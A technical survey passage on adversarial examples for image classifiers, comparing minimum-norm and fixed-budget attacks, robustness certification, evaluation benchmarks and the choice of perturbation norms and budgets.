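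The problem is the reward for going beyond the boundary. Carlini and Wagner's preferred f stays at zero once the network outputs the target label, so the three totals become 4c, 2 and 3, and any c above 1/2 selects the right perturbation. With this kind of f, a large enough c gives the exact minimum even for non-convex problems, provided f rises at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. If f is flat at the boundary, stopping slightly short of it barely increases f, and no finite c gives the exact minimum.

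Even then, the equivalence only concerns optimal solutions, which gradient descent may not find. When f cannot fall below zero, every c above the threshold has the same optimal solution, so raising c further should not lengthen the perturbation. Carlini and Wagner tried values of c from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST. The attack rarely succeeded below 0.1, and above 1 it always succeeded but found longer perturbations. They therefore use a binary search for the smallest c that works. In 70% of cases this came within 5% of the result for the best c, and in 98% of cases within 30%. That best result comes from the same search, so it may itself be longer than the true minimum.

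### Following the boundary

DeepFool, the attack from 2015, does without a penalty. It treats the network as linear around the current point, moves to the nearest boundary of this linear version and repeats the process until the label changes. For two labels separated by the sign of a score f, each step is

new x = x − f(x) × ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖₂²,

where ∇f is the gradient. In the parabola example, the gradient at the start is (−1, −1) and the first step is (0.875, 0.875), with a length of 1.24. The score there is −0.77, so the label has changed and DeepFool stops. Its perturbation is 44% longer than the minimum of 0.858. It has gone past the boundary, and it also points in the wrong direction, because the boundary curves.

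Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found both faults in real networks. They measured the cosine of the angle between DeepFool's perturbation and the direction perpendicular to the boundary, which should be 1. It averaged 0.89 for a small, simple network but only 0.14 for ResNet-18, a deeper one, where the perturbation ran almost parallel to the boundary. Their correction, SuperDeepFool, runs DeepFool until the label changes and then keeps only the part of the perturbation along the gradient at the new point. In the example, this leaves (0.38, 1.05), with a length of 1.12. The direction is almost exactly right, and shortening the perturbation until it just reaches the boundary would reduce its length to 0.858.

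On ResNet-18, the correction raised the cosine to 0.72. On a larger undefended CIFAR-10 network, it cut the median L2 size of the perturbation from 0.26 to 0.09 and increased the number of gradient computations only from 14 to 25. On an ImageNet network, the median fell from 0.31 to 0.09. So the relative perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured with DeepFool, which the previous section compared with 1/√n, are probably too large.

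Croce and Hein trace DeepFool's long perturbations to the fact that nothing in the algorithm pulls it back towards the original image. Their own attack, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack or FAB, repeats four steps:

1. Replace the boundaries around the current point with flat ones, using the gradients, and choose the nearest.
2. Find the closest point on this flat boundary to the current point, and also the closest point to the original image, keeping all pixels within their range.
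3. Move to a weighted average of the two, and slightly beyond it.
4. If the label has changed, record the perturbation if it is the smallest so far, and move a tenth of the way back towards the original image.

A short search along the line to the original image then removes any remaining excess perturbation. In the parabola example, the point that DeepFool reaches gives a new flat approximation of the boundary, whose closest point to the original input is 0.860 away, almost exactly the true minimum. FAB still gives this second point a weight of at most 0.1 in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments, because a flat approximation is reliable only near the point where the algorithm computes it.

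FAB depends on the direction of the gradient and on the ratio of the score to the gradient's length. Multiplying all the logits by a constant changes neither, so very large logits don't make FAB fail, as they did other attacks on distilled networks. Croce and Hein tested this on a defended CIFAR-10 network, with perturbations limited to an L-infinity size of 8/255. PGD, a widely used attack that searches within a fixed size limit, left the network with 90.2% accuracy. After they divided the logits by a million and chose a better step size, PGD reduced accuracy to 2.5%. FAB reduced it to 0.3% without any adjustment.

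### Searching with an adjustable budget

A minimum-norm attack can also set a budget, look for any adversarial example within it, and then change the budget. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea in its attack, FMN. Until FMN finds a first adversarial example, it sets the budget to the current size of the perturbation plus an estimate of the distance to the boundary. The estimate comes from the linear formula, which divides the logit difference by the dual norm of its gradient. In the parabola example, the first budget would be 1.24, the length of DeepFool's first step.

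The attack then moves the perturbation along the gradient, shrinks it to fit the budget and clips pixel values to the valid range. FMN changes the budget by a small percentage, lowering it if the new image is adversarial and raising it if not. The image therefore oscillates across the boundary while moving along it towards a point closer to the original. The percentage falls from 5 or 30% at the start to 0.01% at the end, so the oscillations shrink. This procedure needs no constant c, and switching to another norm changes little more than the rule for shrinking the perturbation. Like the other attacks, it can end at a local minimum.

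All these attacks need the gradients of the network under attack. An attacker without them can compute an adversarial example on a different network and hope that it transfers. Minimal perturbations transfer poorly because they end just beyond the first network's boundary, and the second network's boundary is in a slightly different place. *HORNET* (Wu, Cinà and colleagues, 2025) tested six minimum-norm attacks under L-infinity. All six succeeded on every image against the undefended CIFAR-10 network used to compute the perturbations, but the same perturbations succeeded at most 5.6% of the time against four defended networks.

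HORNET runs a fixed-budget attack on the attacker's own network and tries the result on the target. It doubles the budget until the target's label is wrong, then uses a binary search to find a smaller budget that still works. With PGD as the inner attack, it succeeded on 93.5 to 100% of the images against the same four networks. HORNET could use much larger perturbations and up to 20 queries to the target, so these success rates are not directly comparable with the earlier results. The binary search can also miss a smaller successful budget, because an attack that transfers at one budget may fail at a larger one.

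### How the norm changes the search

The L2 norm suits gradient methods because its gradient reflects the change to every pixel, whereas the L-infinity norm depends only on the largest change. If one pixel has changed by 0.50 and another by 0.49, the L-infinity norm penalizes only the first. Gradient descent then shrinks the first change and lets the second grow until the second is larger and their roles reverse. Carlini and Wagner avoid this oscillation by instead penalizing the total amount by which changes exceed a threshold. Whenever the attack succeeds with every change below the threshold, they lower the threshold by 10% and continue from there.

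L0 is harder still to minimise because the number of changed pixels stays constant under almost every small adjustment and then jumps, so its gradient is zero or undefined. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) chooses pixels greedily, two at a time. For each pair, it uses gradients to estimate how much changing both pixels would raise the target's logit and lower the sum of the other logits. It changes the best pair and repeats until the network outputs the target label. A 299 × 299 image has 268,203 colour values, which form about 36 billion pairs to compare at each step, so JSMA could not run on ImageNet.

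Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack works in the opposite direction. It first finds an adversarial example with the L2 attack, which may change any pixel. It then estimates each pixel's contribution by multiplying the pixel's change by the gradient, permanently resets the least useful pixel to its original value, and reruns the L2 attack on the rest, repeating these steps until the L2 attack fails. For random targets, it changed an average of 16 pixels on MNIST, compared with 45 for the better of two JSMA versions, and succeeded on every ImageNet photograph. Neither method can undo an early choice, so a smaller and quite different set of pixels might also have worked.

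Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with a smooth function. Each change rᵢ contributes

rᵢ² / (rᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

An unchanged value counts as 0, a change of 0.01 as 0.09, and a change of 0.3 as 0.99. This function has a useful gradient, but on its own it leads to images in which nearly every value has changed very slightly. The attack therefore sets all changes below a threshold to zero after each step, raising the threshold while the image is adversarial and lowering it otherwise.

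On the CIFAR-10 network that was hardest to fool in the main comparison, σ-zero changed a median of 32 of the 3,072 colour values, while FMN changed 52. On an undefended ImageNet network, σ-zero's median was 5. The next-best results came from an older attack that starts at an image with another label and follows the boundary. Its medians were 34 on the CIFAR-10 network and 7 on the ImageNet network, but it took nearly 200 times as long as σ-zero per ImageNet photograph. Because this older attack was among the best available, earlier L0 results probably overstated the number of values an attacker needs to change.

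### Attacks give upper bounds

A successful attack proves that the minimal distance is at most the size of its perturbation, but a smaller perturbation may exist. A failed attack proves nothing about the distance. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) objects that using attack results to measure robustness mixes up the strength of the network with the strength of the attack.

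The difference can be large. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues ran seven attacks on an MNIST network trained to resist them. DDN (the forerunner of FMN) and ALMA are also minimum-norm attacks.

| Attack | Success rate | Median L2 size | Gradient computations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA | 100% | 1.26 | 1,000 |
| FMN | 89.08% | 1.34 | 1,000 |
| SuperDeepFool | 100% | 1.37 | 52 |
| DDN | 99.27% | 1.46 | 1,000 |
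| FAB | 99.98% | 3.34 | 10,000 |
| DeepFool | 93.4% | 5.31 | 43 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 4.63% | none | 90,000 |

Carlini and Wagner's attack, which had defeated defensive distillation on every image, failed on more than 95% of images here, despite using far more computation than any other attack. If tested only with DeepFool, the network would look about four times as robust as it does with ALMA. Pintor and colleagues found a similar gap on another MNIST network, trained against L-infinity attacks. Even with settings tuned separately for each image, Carlini and Wagner's attack found perturbations with a median L2 size of 4.22, compared with 1.23 for FMN.

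No attack is best everywhere. FAB does badly in the table, but for an ordinary ImageNet network its median perturbation was 0.10, close to SuperDeepFool's 0.09 and about half the 0.21 from Carlini and Wagner's attack. It is therefore sensible to run several attacks and keep the smallest perturbation found for each image. Every successful perturbation gives a valid upper bound on the smallest one, so adding a weak attack can't make the result worse. Attacks that rely on the same gradients may still fail together.

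### Lower bounds and CLEVER

To prove that an input is safe up to some distance, we need to know how fast the scores can change. Let g be the current label's score minus another label's, and let L be the largest dual norm of g's gradient anywhere within a distance R of the input. A perturbation of size s, with s no larger than R, can lower g by at most L × s. The label therefore cannot change if s is also smaller than g/L for every other label. Researchers call this kind of proven lower bound a certified bound. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the bound equals the exact minimal distance from the formula in the previous section.

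In the parabola example, x₂ cannot exceed 1.18 within a distance of 0.68 from the start, so the gradient's length is at most 2.57 there. A perturbation of size 0.68 can therefore lower the score by at most 1.75, which is not quite enough to make it negative, so the minimal distance is at least 0.68. SuperDeepFool's perturbation gives an upper bound of 1.12. The true minimal distance is 0.858.

For a deep network, the largest gradient is hard to find. Multiplying an upper limit for each layer gives a valid value of L, but it is usually far too large because the layers' worst cases rarely coincide. If the limit for each of ten layers is twice as large as it needs to be, the certified distance is about a thousand times too small. Weng and colleagues cite a tighter 2017 formula by Hein and Andriushchenko, but it applies only to networks with one hidden layer.

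Their own method, CLEVER, estimates L instead. It computes the gradient at many random points around the input and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to infer the largest gradient from the sample. The method is fast enough for large ImageNet networks and does not depend on any attack. Its scores agreed well with the sizes of the perturbations that strong attacks found. The scores were also somewhat higher for distilled networks, indicating more robustness, which fits the modest increase in distance that Carlini and Wagner measured.

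The result is still an estimate, not a guaranteed bound. If the sample misses a small region with a steep gradient, the estimate of L may be too low and the supposed lower bound too high. In the parabola example, an extreme case would be to sample only the starting point. The gradient there has length 1.41, which gives a "safe" distance of 1.75/1.41 = 1.24, although a perturbation of 0.86 is enough to change the label. CLEVER uses many points and extrapolates beyond them, which makes such a large error less likely but does not rule it out.

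### Exact solutions

An exact solver has to rule out every perturbation shorter than the one it returns. For a ReLU network, it can treat the on-off state of each unit as an extra unknown. Suppose a unit receives z and outputs y, and z must lie between a negative number l and a positive number u. The solver adds a variable a, which can only be 0 or 1, and requires

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u × a, and y ≤ z − l × (1 − a).

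If a is 1, these conditions force y to equal z. If a is 0, they force y to be zero and z to be zero or negative. Together they describe the ReLU exactly, and all of them are linear except the restriction on a. Under L1 or L-infinity, the minimal perturbation is therefore the solution of a mixed-integer linear program, a standard problem for which general software exists. The software fixes some of the on-off states and computes a lower bound on the size of any perturbation consistent with them. If this bound is larger than the smallest perturbation found so far, the software discards every pattern with those states at once.

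Reluplex, a solver from 2017, determines whether any perturbation up to a given size changes the label. If one does, the solver returns an adversarial example. Otherwise, the size tested is a certified lower bound on the minimal distance. A researcher can repeat the check with larger and smaller sizes to narrow down that distance as precisely as they like.

The number of on-off patterns limits both approaches. In 2018, Weng and colleagues considered solvers like Reluplex practical only for very small networks. Two years later, Croce and Hein still said that the mixed-integer approach required too much computation for large, normally trained networks. Some forms of robust training make the task easier by reducing the number of units that can switch on or off within the range of allowed perturbations. A unit that cannot switch needs no extra variable.

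Exact minima are not available for large networks, so researchers compare attacks with one another. Weng and colleagues mention a 2016 case in which a method based on linear programming found smaller perturbations than the L-BFGS attack, so the L-BFGS results cannot have been minimal. The 2025 benchmark AttackBench systematically compares each attack with a reference, the best result that any tested attack achieved on the same network. Cinà and colleagues report that σ-zero comes very close to this reference under L0. An attack could match the reference perfectly and still overestimate the minimal distance if all the tested attacks missed the same closer adversarial examples.

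## One budget for all inputs, or the smallest perturbation for each

Most published robustness figures do not come from minimal perturbations. The evaluator instead fixes one budget ε for all inputs and counts an attack as successful if it produces a wrong label within that budget. The attacker needs any perturbation r with

C(x + r) ≠ y, D(x, x + r) ≤ ε, and x + r a valid input,

where y is the correct label. Under a budget of 0.031, perturbations of size 0.001 and 0.030 are equally good, and one of size 0.032 is a failure.

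The attack success rate is the share of inputs on which the attack succeeds. *AttackBench*, by Cinà, Rony and colleagues, calculates it over all inputs, so it and the measured robust accuracy add up to 100%. Other papers, including *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), leave out inputs that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. If accuracy is 80% without an attack and 50% under attack, the success rate is 50% by the first convention and 37.5% by the second.

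### FGSM and PGD

A fixed-budget attack usually tries to make the loss for the correct label as large as possible within the budget. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, does this in one step:

new x = x + ε × sign(∇L),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The method treats the loss as linear around x. Under an L-infinity budget, every pixel may change by ε regardless of the others, so the best perturbation for a linear loss changes each pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

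For a linear classifier with two labels, FGSM is exact. In the earlier example with the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 4 and the starting point (2, 2), a budget of 1 only lowers the score from 10 to 3, so the attack fails, while a budget of 1.5 lowers it to −0.5 and changes the label. The label changes at the minimal L-infinity distance, about 1.43.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If a step takes the image outside the allowed region, PGD moves it back to the nearest allowed point. For example, if a pixel starts at 0.50 with a budget of 0.03 and a step takes it to 0.54, PGD resets it to 0.53.

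Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested FGSM and PGD on a CIFAR-10 network they had trained to resist attacks. Its accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. All three attacks had the same budget, so the differences between them come only from how well each one searches.

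They also started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were all similar. They conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better than PGD. The conjecture held up well for their own network, but not for many later defences.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blame PGD's failures on its fixed step size and on the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient vanishes when the logits are very large. Their improved version, APGD, starts with large steps. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if progress has been poor and continues from the best point so far. It can also use a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

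−(correct label's logit − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit).

Multiplying all the logits by a constant does not change this ratio, so large logits no longer hide the gradient.

AutoAttack combines four attacks: APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with a targeted version of DLR, the minimum-norm attack FAB, and Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's scores but no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 defended networks. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. For one MNIST network, it fell from 64.25% to zero. When each attack was used alone, APGD with DLR left robust accuracy almost 12 points higher than the best attack did in its worst case, and the other three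 left it 59 to 89 points higher in theirs.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. The budgets for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 labels, are 8/255 under L-infinity and 0.5 under L2, and the L-infinity budget for ImageNet is 4/255. The leaderboard excludes classifiers with zero gradients, random behaviour or an internal optimisation loop, because these features often make attacks fail without making the classifier much more robust. If another attack finds a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack, the leaderboard shows that figure too.

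*VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness. But weaker tests are still common. For example, *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* measures "standard robust accuracy" on CIFAR with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255.

### From minimal distances to the robustness curve

An input withstands every perturbation up to size ε exactly when its minimal distance is greater than ε. Therefore,

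robust accuracy at ε = share of inputs with a minimal distance above ε,

where inputs that the classifier already gets wrong have distance zero. If we know the minimal distance of every test input, we know the robust accuracy at every budget. Plotting one against the other gives the robustness curve, which starts at the ordinary accuracy and never rises. The area under the curve is the average minimal distance. A fixed-budget evaluation estimates a single point on it.

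Suppose every input has a minimal distance of 0.035 for model A. For model B, half the inputs have a minimal distance of 0.02 and the other half 0.10.

| Budget | Robust accuracy of A | Robust accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 (about 0.016) | 100% | 100% |
| 8/255 (about 0.031) | 100% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.11 | 0% | 0% |

A is better against an attacker who cannot exceed 8/255, and B is better against one who can reach 0.05. The average minimal distance favours B, at 0.06 compared with 0.035 for A, even though half of B's inputs are easier to attack than any of A's.

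Göpfert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed reporting the whole curve instead of single points. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, then showed that the curves of real networks cross. They used PGD to attack small CIFAR-10 networks that differed in how they had been trained:

| Training method | Robust accuracy at 1/255 | At 4/255 | At 8/255 |
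|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Adversarial training with a margin penalty | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin penalties for L1 and L-infinity | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, ranks first at a budget of 1/255 and last at 8/255. Risse and colleagues also looked at 22 robustness papers from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 and found that 12 reported results for only one budget.

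For a linear classifier with two labels, changing the norm only stretches or compresses the curve, because the distance formula divides every score by the same dual norm of the weights. The amount of stretching depends on the weights, so the curves of two linear classifiers may cross under one norm but not under another.

Attacks give only upper bounds on minimal distances, so a measured curve can lie above the true one but never below it. Two measured curves may therefore cross because the attack worked better on one network than on the other.

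### AttackBench's optimality measure

On the same network and images, a stronger attack produces a lower curve. AttackBench uses this to score attacks against its reference, the smallest distance that any tested attack has found for each image. The reference curve reaches zero at some budget ε₀. An attack's score is

optimality = (a × ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (a × ε₀ − area under the reference curve),

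where a is the network's accuracy on unaltered images. An attack that never succeeds within ε₀ has an area of a × ε₀ and scores 0, and one that matches the reference on every image scores 1.

Suppose the reference has found the true distances for model B, so its area is 0.06 and ε₀ is 0.10. If another attack finds 0.03 instead of 0.02 for the weaker half of the inputs, its area is 0.065 and its optimality is (0.10 − 0.065)/(0.10 − 0.06), or 0.875. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) explains that areas from different networks are not comparable because the area depends on the network's ordinary accuracy. Optimality corrects for this, and AttackBench averages it over several networks.

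An attack designed for a fixed budget can also work very well at finding minimal perturbations. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and allowed each one 2,000 queries per image, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the network. For fixed-budget attacks, they added a search for the smallest budget that works. With this search, a targeted version of APGD had the highest L-infinity optimality on both CIFAR-10 (97.6%) and ImageNet (99.2%), ahead of the attacks designed to find minimal perturbations.

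An attack's results also depended on its implementation. On CIFAR-10 under L1, APGD had an optimality of 90.9% in its original code and 26% in another library. The other library ran five random starts instead of one, which used up the queries before the search could reach smaller budgets.

Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) had earlier built a similar reference in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, using 576 attacks made by recombining parts of known ones. They found that the best attack depended on the type of data, the assumed threat and whether the network had been trained to resist attacks.

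### Ensembles that estimate the whole curve

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) combined minimum-norm attacks into ensembles to estimate whole robustness curves. They started with a pool of seven attacks, including σ-zero, FMN and a new minimum-norm version of APGD, with optional restarts and targeted runs. An algorithm then divided queries among the attacks, at each step making the addition that raised average optimality the most per extra query. The resulting ensembles use up to 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image.

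The team used 17 defended networks to build the ensembles and another 13 to test them, with 1,000 images per network. AutoAttack does not return minimal distances, so they ran it at ten budgets for each network and drew straight lines between the results to approximate its curve. The table shows the number of test networks on which the ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack.

| Norm | Whole curve, with 4,000 / 8,000 / 12,000 queries | Standard budget only, with 4,000 / 8,000 / 12,000 queries |
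|---|---|---|
| L1 | 8 / 12 / 13 | 2 / 7 / 10 |
| L2 | 12 / 12 / 12 | 13 / 13 / 13 |
| L-infinity | 9 / 10 / 10 | 4 / 5 / 5 |

The results for the standard budget are the fairer comparison because they need no interpolation and do not depend on a reference curve that comes from the ensembles' own pool of attacks. With 12,000 queries, robust accuracy under L2 was on average 1.5 points lower against the ensemble than against AutoAttack, so AutoAttack had noticeably overestimated robustness. Under L-infinity, robust accuracy was 0.2 points higher against the ensemble, so AutoAttack was slightly better at the task it was designed for.

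AutoAttack used between about 200 and 7,000 queries per image for one budget, depending on the network and the norm. An ensemble with 12,000 queries needs more, but it covers every budget.

To see how much rankings depend on the budget, Scionis and colleagues ranked the networks by robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ten budgets. Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved five or more places. Under L-infinity, all ten ImageNet defences moved at least two. Some movement is expected, because a ranking at a very small budget is close to a ranking by ordinary accuracy. Above the standard L-infinity budget, only one pair of networks changed places, so the usual L-infinity rankings may be more reliable for larger attacks than the overall movement suggests.

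The study also proposes a ranking that does not require a choice of budget. For each image, the best distance is the largest minimal distance among the compared networks. A network's index is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the curve of best distances. If models A and B are tested on the same inputs, the best distances are 0.035 for half the inputs and 0.10 for the other half, which average 0.0675. A therefore scores 0.52 and B scores 0.89, although A is much better at 8/255. The index weights every budget equally up to the largest best distance, which is also a choice about which attacks matter. Its scores can change when someone adds a network to the comparison.

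### The case for a fixed budget

If everyone uses the same budget and the same attack, results from different papers are comparable. Testing a single budget also takes little computation. FGSM needs one gradient, and AutoAttack stops working on an image as soon as one of its attacks succeeds. To find the minimal distance, an attack must keep searching for a smaller perturbation after its first success.

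A fixed budget also provides a direct objective for training:

minimise, over the network's weights, the average of the largest loss within the budget.

Mądry and colleagues use PGD to approximate the largest loss, then adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images. Danskin's theorem, a standard result in optimisation, justifies this if the loss function is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for their networks, but the loss under attack fell steadily during training.

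Training on minimum-norm perturbations was too slow for extensive experiments when L-BFGS was the method available to find them. FGSM made adversarial training practical. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut an MNIST network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that at large budgets, networks trained with FGSM had no resistance to PGD.

Training for one budget may also produce a network that is robust only up to that budget. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained with a budget of 0.3 lost accuracy sharply when perturbations were slightly larger. Risse and colleagues saw the slope of the curve change near the training budget for two other networks, and warn that training could move the decision boundaries only just beyond the tested distance.

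The other advantage of a budget is that it lets an experiment refute a claim of robustness. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give the example of a defence claimed to be robust to L2 perturbations of size up to 1.5. An attack refutes this claim only if it succeeds within that limit. Success under a different norm may show that the defence has little practical value, but it does not disprove the claim. If an attacker faces a limit in practice, such as the largest change a system will accept, robust accuracy at that limit is the relevant figure.

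### Where 8/255 came from

The first L-infinity budgets were chosen for technical reasons. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.007 in their ImageNet example, which matched the smallest step in the image's 8-bit encoding, in line with their argument about precision. For MNIST they used 0.25, because the pixels are nearly all black or white and people can still read the altered digits. The precision argument does not support a budget of 8/255, which is eight brightness steps and therefore large enough for an 8-bit image to record.

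Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. They write that the allowed perturbations should capture perceptual similarity, but they do not explain why they chose 8. Their public models became a common test for new attacks, which probably helped spread the number. By 2020, Risse and colleagues knew of no published reasons for the usual budgets. RobustBench adopted thresholds "established in the literature", explaining that the true label should stay the same within them. *SORA* (2026) uses 8/255 for most of its image datasets because earlier work did, but lowers it to 3/255 for greyscale medical images to keep the changes imperceptible and the labels correct.

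Two papers have looked at what larger budgets do to CIFAR-10 images:

- *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) finds that attacked images look similar to the originals at 8/255. At 16/255 some look partly altered, and at 32/255 the change often alters the true label.
- *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) describes perturbations of 16/255 as barely detectable, and the class as hard to recognise at 30/255.

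These judgements are based on example images, but they all place 8/255 well below the point where CIFAR-10 images become unrecognisable. They would justify 6/255 or 12/255 about as well. The only limit that follows from arithmetic is half the brightness range, which is far higher. With that budget, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can tell them apart.

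## What each norm counts as small

The changes an attacker can make with a budget of 0.5 depend on the norm. Under L-infinity, the attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey. Under L1 or L2, changing a single colour value by half the brightness range uses up the whole budget. Researchers call the set of all perturbations within a budget a ball, though its shape differs greatly among the four norms.

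### The shapes of the balls

For an image with only two values, the L-infinity ball is a square with sides parallel to the axes, the L2 ball is a disc, and the L1 ball is a square standing on one corner. With three values, these shapes become a cube, a sphere and an octahedron.

The norms lead to different attacks because their balls have different shapes. If the score is linear, some corner of the L1 diamond or the L-infinity square always gives the largest change in score. Only one value changes at a corner of the diamond, while every value changes by the full budget at a corner of the square. The L2 ball has no corners, so its best perturbation can point in any direction. This is why the solutions differed in the earlier linear example, and attacks on neural networks tend to follow the same pattern.

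For two values and a budget of one change, the L0 ball is instead a cross formed by the two axes. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks*, show the case of three values and a budget of two, where the ball is three planes that cross at the original image. The ball has one flat piece for every choice of pixels that the attacker could change. For an MNIST digit and a budget of two pixels, it has 306,936 pieces.

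L0 meets two of the three conditions for a norm: only a perturbation that changes nothing has size zero, and the size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes. It fails the third because doubling a perturbation leaves its L0 size unchanged. As a result, its ball is not convex. The perturbations (1, 0) and (0, 1) each change one value, but the point halfway between them, (0.5, 0.5), changes two.

Most methods that prove robustness work with convex sets, so Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen looked for the smallest convex set that contains the L0 ball. If every pixel of the original image is in the middle of its range, and we count the largest possible change to a pixel as 1, this set is the part of the L1 ball that lies within the pixel range. The L1 norm is therefore a natural convex substitute for L0.

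Cutting the L1 ball down to the valid pixel range matters more than the volume removed suggests. With 20 pixels and a budget of two, only about 0.002% of the ball's volume lies outside the valid range, but that volume is at the corners, where a linear score changes most. Suppose that changing the most influential pixel as far as possible lowers the score by 5, and doing the same to the next pixel lowers it by 1. An attacker who may change two pixels can then lower the score by 6. The uncut L1 ball would allow a drop of 10, because it includes changing the first pixel twice as far as its range permits.

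L1 attacks had a similar flaw. In *Mind the Box* (2021), Croce and Hein point out that an L1 attacker's perturbation must stay inside both the L1 ball and the valid pixel range. No value can change by more than 1, so an attacker with an L1 budget of 12 has to change at least 12 values to use it all. Established gradient attacks did not account for this combined limit when choosing their steps. Croce and Hein's corrected attack was stronger and showed that earlier papers had overestimated robustness under L1.

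### The reasons for using each norm

L0 suits an attacker who can alter only a few pixels but can change each one by any amount. Carlini and Wagner credit Papernot and colleagues with the argument for using it, and note that the main security claims for defensive distillation were also made under L0. L2, the norm used in the 2013 experiments, can stay small when many pixels change slightly. L1 limits the total change but not the number of pixels changed, and it is easier to work with than L0 because its ball is convex.

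The original reason for using L-infinity was the limited precision of digital images, described earlier. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, call this a "reasonable but arbitrary choice". They object that changing one corner pixel by ε has the same L-infinity size as changing every pixel by ε, although the second change is much more noticeable. Carlini and Wagner take no position on which norm is best and say that none matches human perception perfectly.

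### Converting one budget into another

For any perturbation r of n values, the sizes under the three true norms obey

‖r‖∞ ≤ ‖r‖₂ ≤ ‖r‖₁,

‖r‖₂ ≤ √n × ‖r‖∞ and ‖r‖₁ ≤ n × ‖r‖∞.

The sizes in the first line are equal when only one value changes. Those in the second line reach their limits when all values change by the same amount.

A 32 × 32 colour image, the size used in CIFAR-10, has 3,072 values. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows each of them to change by up to 0.031, so the perturbation can have an L2 size of up to 8/255 × √3,072 = 1.74, an L1 size of up to 96, and an L0 size of up to 3,072, or 1,024 if we count whole pixels. The usual CIFAR-10 budgets for L2 and L1 are much lower, at 0.5 and 12.

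Changing one value from 0 to 1 gives a perturbation of size 1 under all four norms. That is a twelfth of the L1 budget, but twice the L2 budget and 32 times the L-infinity budget.

The table compares three perturbations with the usual budgets.

| Perturbation | L0 | L1 (budget 12) | L2 (budget 0.5) | L-infinity (budget 0.031) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value changes by 8/255 | 3,072 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
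| One value changes by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One value changes by 0.1, the others by 2/255 | 3,072 | 24.2 | 0.45 | 0.1 |

Of the last three budgets, the first perturbation is within only the L-infinity budget, the second only the L1 budget and the third only the L2 budget. If all three perturbations changed the classifier's label, an evaluator using L-infinity would count only the first as a successful attack, and an evaluator using L1 would count only the second.

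The usual budgets also differ in how far they let an attacker move every value at once. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values equally can move each one by 8 brightness steps under the L-infinity budget, 2.3 steps under the L2 budget and just under one step under the L1 budget. If each changed value moves by 8 steps (8/255), the L2 budget allows 254 changed values and the L1 budget allows 382. Robust accuracies under different norms therefore don't measure the same difficulty on different scales.

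### Goodfellow's nearest digits

Goodfellow (2018) argues for L-infinity on different grounds in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a lecture write-up. In his view, a norm is useful because it lets researchers label new images without asking people to label each one, which is slow and expensive. If all images within some distance of a labelled image have the same true label, researchers can copy that label. The budget should then be as large as possible without changing the true label, even if the changes are visible, so that the test covers as many images as possible.

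To compare norms, Goodfellow looked for the closest pairs of MNIST digits with different labels. He left out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. He then compared these distances with the distance between a 4 and a noisy copy of the same 4, in which every pixel had changed at random by up to 0.3.

| Pair | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest under L0: a 3 and a 7 | 63 | 35.0 | 4.86 | 1.0 |
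| Closest under L1: a 7 and a 9 | 91 | 19.9 | 3.21 | 0.996 |
| Closest under L2: a 4 and a 9 | 110 | 21.7 | 2.83 | 1.0 |
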